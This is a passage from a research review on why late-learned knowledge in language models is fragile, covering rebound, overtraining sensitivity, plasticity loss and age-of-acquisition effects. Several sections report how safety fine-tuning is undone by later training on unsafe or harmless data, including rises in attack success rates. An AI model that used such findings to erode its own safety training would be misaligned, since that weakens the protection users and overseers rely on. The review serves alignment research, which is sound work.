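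The other consequence, rebound, is that a fine-tuned model quickly returns to its earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

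The effect of the positive examples is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Using ten times as many makes k ten times smaller, so the model should lose what it learned from them more slowly, but it lost it faster. Ji and colleagues attribute this to how far the model had moved from its pretrained behaviour, but the theorem compares only dataset sizes.

A more basic objection is that elasticity predicts an effect of quantity, not order. The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, so it would apply unchanged if the fine-tuning examples came first. Elasticity fits the evidence that frequent facts are harder to suppress. But timing made a difference even when quantity was fixed, for the *Hubble* passages and for the music that Feng and colleagues moved between phases.

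Elasticity is also hard to apply to isolated facts. A model trained to give safe answers can revert to the unsafe ones in its pretraining data, but that data contains no alternative birth year for an invented person. Reverting to the pretrained state would only spread the probability over many years again.

### Other explanations of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that depends on the variety of a model's answers. Let p be the probability of a safe answer, C₊ the chance that two randomly drawn safe answers are identical, and C₋ the same chance for unsafe answers. In the simplest case, with answers of one token and no influence between different tokens or examples,

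rebound = −p × C₊ + (1 − p) × C₋

With p = 0.9 and C₋ = 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 if every safe answer is the same refusal (C₊ = 1), but only −0.08 if the safe answers are ten equally likely refusals (C₊ = 0.1). The formula doesn't include the size of the pretraining data.

Late knowledge could be fragile because fine-tuning data is often narrow. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data by teaching models to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten sentences, ordinary written answers, or answers in ten styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on less varied answers lost it faster, even when the next round of training used general instructions unrelated to safety. The same narrow data might therefore teach equally fragile knowledge at any point in training.

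They also found traces of safety training that wouldn't be there if the model had simply returned to its pretrained state. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to its original level. In one run, the average log probability per token of the safe answers after the unsafe training was −1.15 for the model with 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 for the one with 1,024. It was −1.38 in the original model, though that model hadn't been through the unsafe training. Models with more safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster.

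There is some direct evidence of movement towards the pretrained model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those that produced the largest weight updates or those whose updates were close to the median size. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on the original model, 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest updates, and 5.8% after training on the median ones.

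The large-update examples also left the model's predictions closer to the pretrained model's, with a divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18. The datasets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain this difference. Larger updates pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights. The correlation between update size and movement in that direction was between 0.18 and 0.41 in parts of the last layer and close to zero in the middle layers.

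### Overtraining and sensitivity

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, argue that long pretraining makes a model easier to damage. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterward it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining, and they did not find it in OLMo 7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

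To study the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They call this progressive sensitivity.

They explain it with the kind of two-layer linear network that Feng and colleagues later used. Suppose the weight matrices are d by d and the noise added to each weight has variance γ². Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the noise in each layer now also passes through the larger weights in the other, which adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. The feature is worth learning only if

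σ > 2dγ²

With d at 100 and γ at 0.1, the threshold is 2. A feature of strength 5 has a benefit of 25 and a penalty of 10, while one of strength 1 has a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 2. The network learns strong features first, so if it trains long enough, it adds features that make it worse once noise is present. In this model, late features are less worthwhile because they are weak, which is also why the network learns them late.

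Progressive sensitivity and elasticity conflict about what happens to early knowledge. According to the elasticity theorem, what a model learns from a larger pretraining dataset should be better protected from later changes. But Springer and colleagues found that the longer a model was pretrained, the more fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate damaged its predictions on web text.

The falling learning rate may explain part of this. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes overtraining to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in the worst direction. In ordinary gradient descent, sharpness climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate lets sharpness double. Language model optimisers may not follow this rule exactly, but other studies have found that lowering the rate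 leads them into sharper regions too.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, higher rates did more damage to general abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the damage depends on sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning times the square of the distance moved, so doubling the distance would quadruple the damage. That sharpness grew with more pretraining, but a higher peak learning rate reduced it.

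The OLMo 1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so comparing them can't separate the effects of training length and learning rate decay. In the smaller models, the rate fell to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with training length. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the two effects remain partly mixed.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that has lost plasticity learns too little from new data, unlike a sensitive network, which changes too much. Kim and colleagues' work on knowledge entropy is one version of this idea. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested for plasticity loss without a long learning-rate decay. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. They repeated this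 cycle up to 48 times, and after each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They restarted the optimiser and the learning rate for every language.

The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model started to get worse only after the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it declined. Every model eventually declined. The researchers also found a loss of plasticity when they mixed the languages throughout, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes of data.

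Seven cycles are about 280 billion tokens. For the 83-million-parameter model, that is about 3,400 tokens per parameter, roughly four times the ratio in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. However, the number of tokens before the decline grew more slowly than model size, so a larger model should reach the decline at a lower ratio. The test also measures only how fast a model learns, and a model could learn a fact slowly and still retain it well.

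### Critical periods and age of acquisition

Later training can't undo some effects of early training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurring lasted long enough, accuracy never fully recovered. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm. The critical period therefore seems to affect basic visual processing, whose closest equivalent in a language model would be general skills rather than individual facts.

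Research on age of acquisition is closer to the question about facts. People recognise words they learned early in life faster than words they learned later. In *Age of Acquisition Effects in Adult Lexical Processing Reflect Loss of Plasticity in Maturing Systems* (2000), Ellis and Lambon Ralph reproduced this effect in a small network by training it on some patterns from the start and adding others later, while continuing to train on the early ones. At the end of training, the network still handled the early patterns better. Ellis and Lambon Ralph attributed this to a gradual loss of plasticity, which left the network less able to tell the late patterns apart.

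The early patterns in that experiment kept recurring, as a famous date does in pretraining. Rubruck and colleagues tested what happens when early items become rarer. In one group, exceptions made up half of the first block and none of the last, although each bug appeared as often overall as in the other groups. In this group, 19% of people ended up following both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 65% of those who met most of the exceptions late. For the networks, the figures were 29% and 51%. The learners had apparently overwritten the early exceptions.

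Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, found little advantage for early words in models that learned to read words with normal spelling patterns, because what the models learned from early words also helped with later ones. The advantage appeared when early and late words had nothing in common. If language models behave similarly, late learning should be a much clearer disadvantage for randomly assigned birthdays than for facts that fit what the model already knows.

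### Observations that would separate the theories

If loss of flexibility covers both sensitivity and loss of plasticity, there are three pairs of theories to separate:

- Feature formation and elasticity: train one model on music mixed into pretraining and another on the same amount of music in a separate phase afterwards, at the same learning rate, then train both on chemistry. Elasticity predicts the same final music loss, while feature formation predicts a lower loss with mixing. The experiments by Feng and colleagues favour feature formation, but their learning rate also differed between phases.
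- Feature formation and loss of flexibility: start mixing in the same amount of music after 10%, 50% or 90% of pretraining, with a constant learning rate and equal training afterwards. In the linear network, web text leaves the specialised features unchanged, so a longer delay should make no difference. Loss of flexibility predicts that the model learns or retains less with each delay.
- Elasticity and loss of flexibility: give the same fine-tuning to checkpoints with more and more pretraining, all with the same final learning rate, and measure the loss on web text. Elasticity predicts less damage as the pretraining data grows, and progressive sensitivity predicts more. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained showed more.
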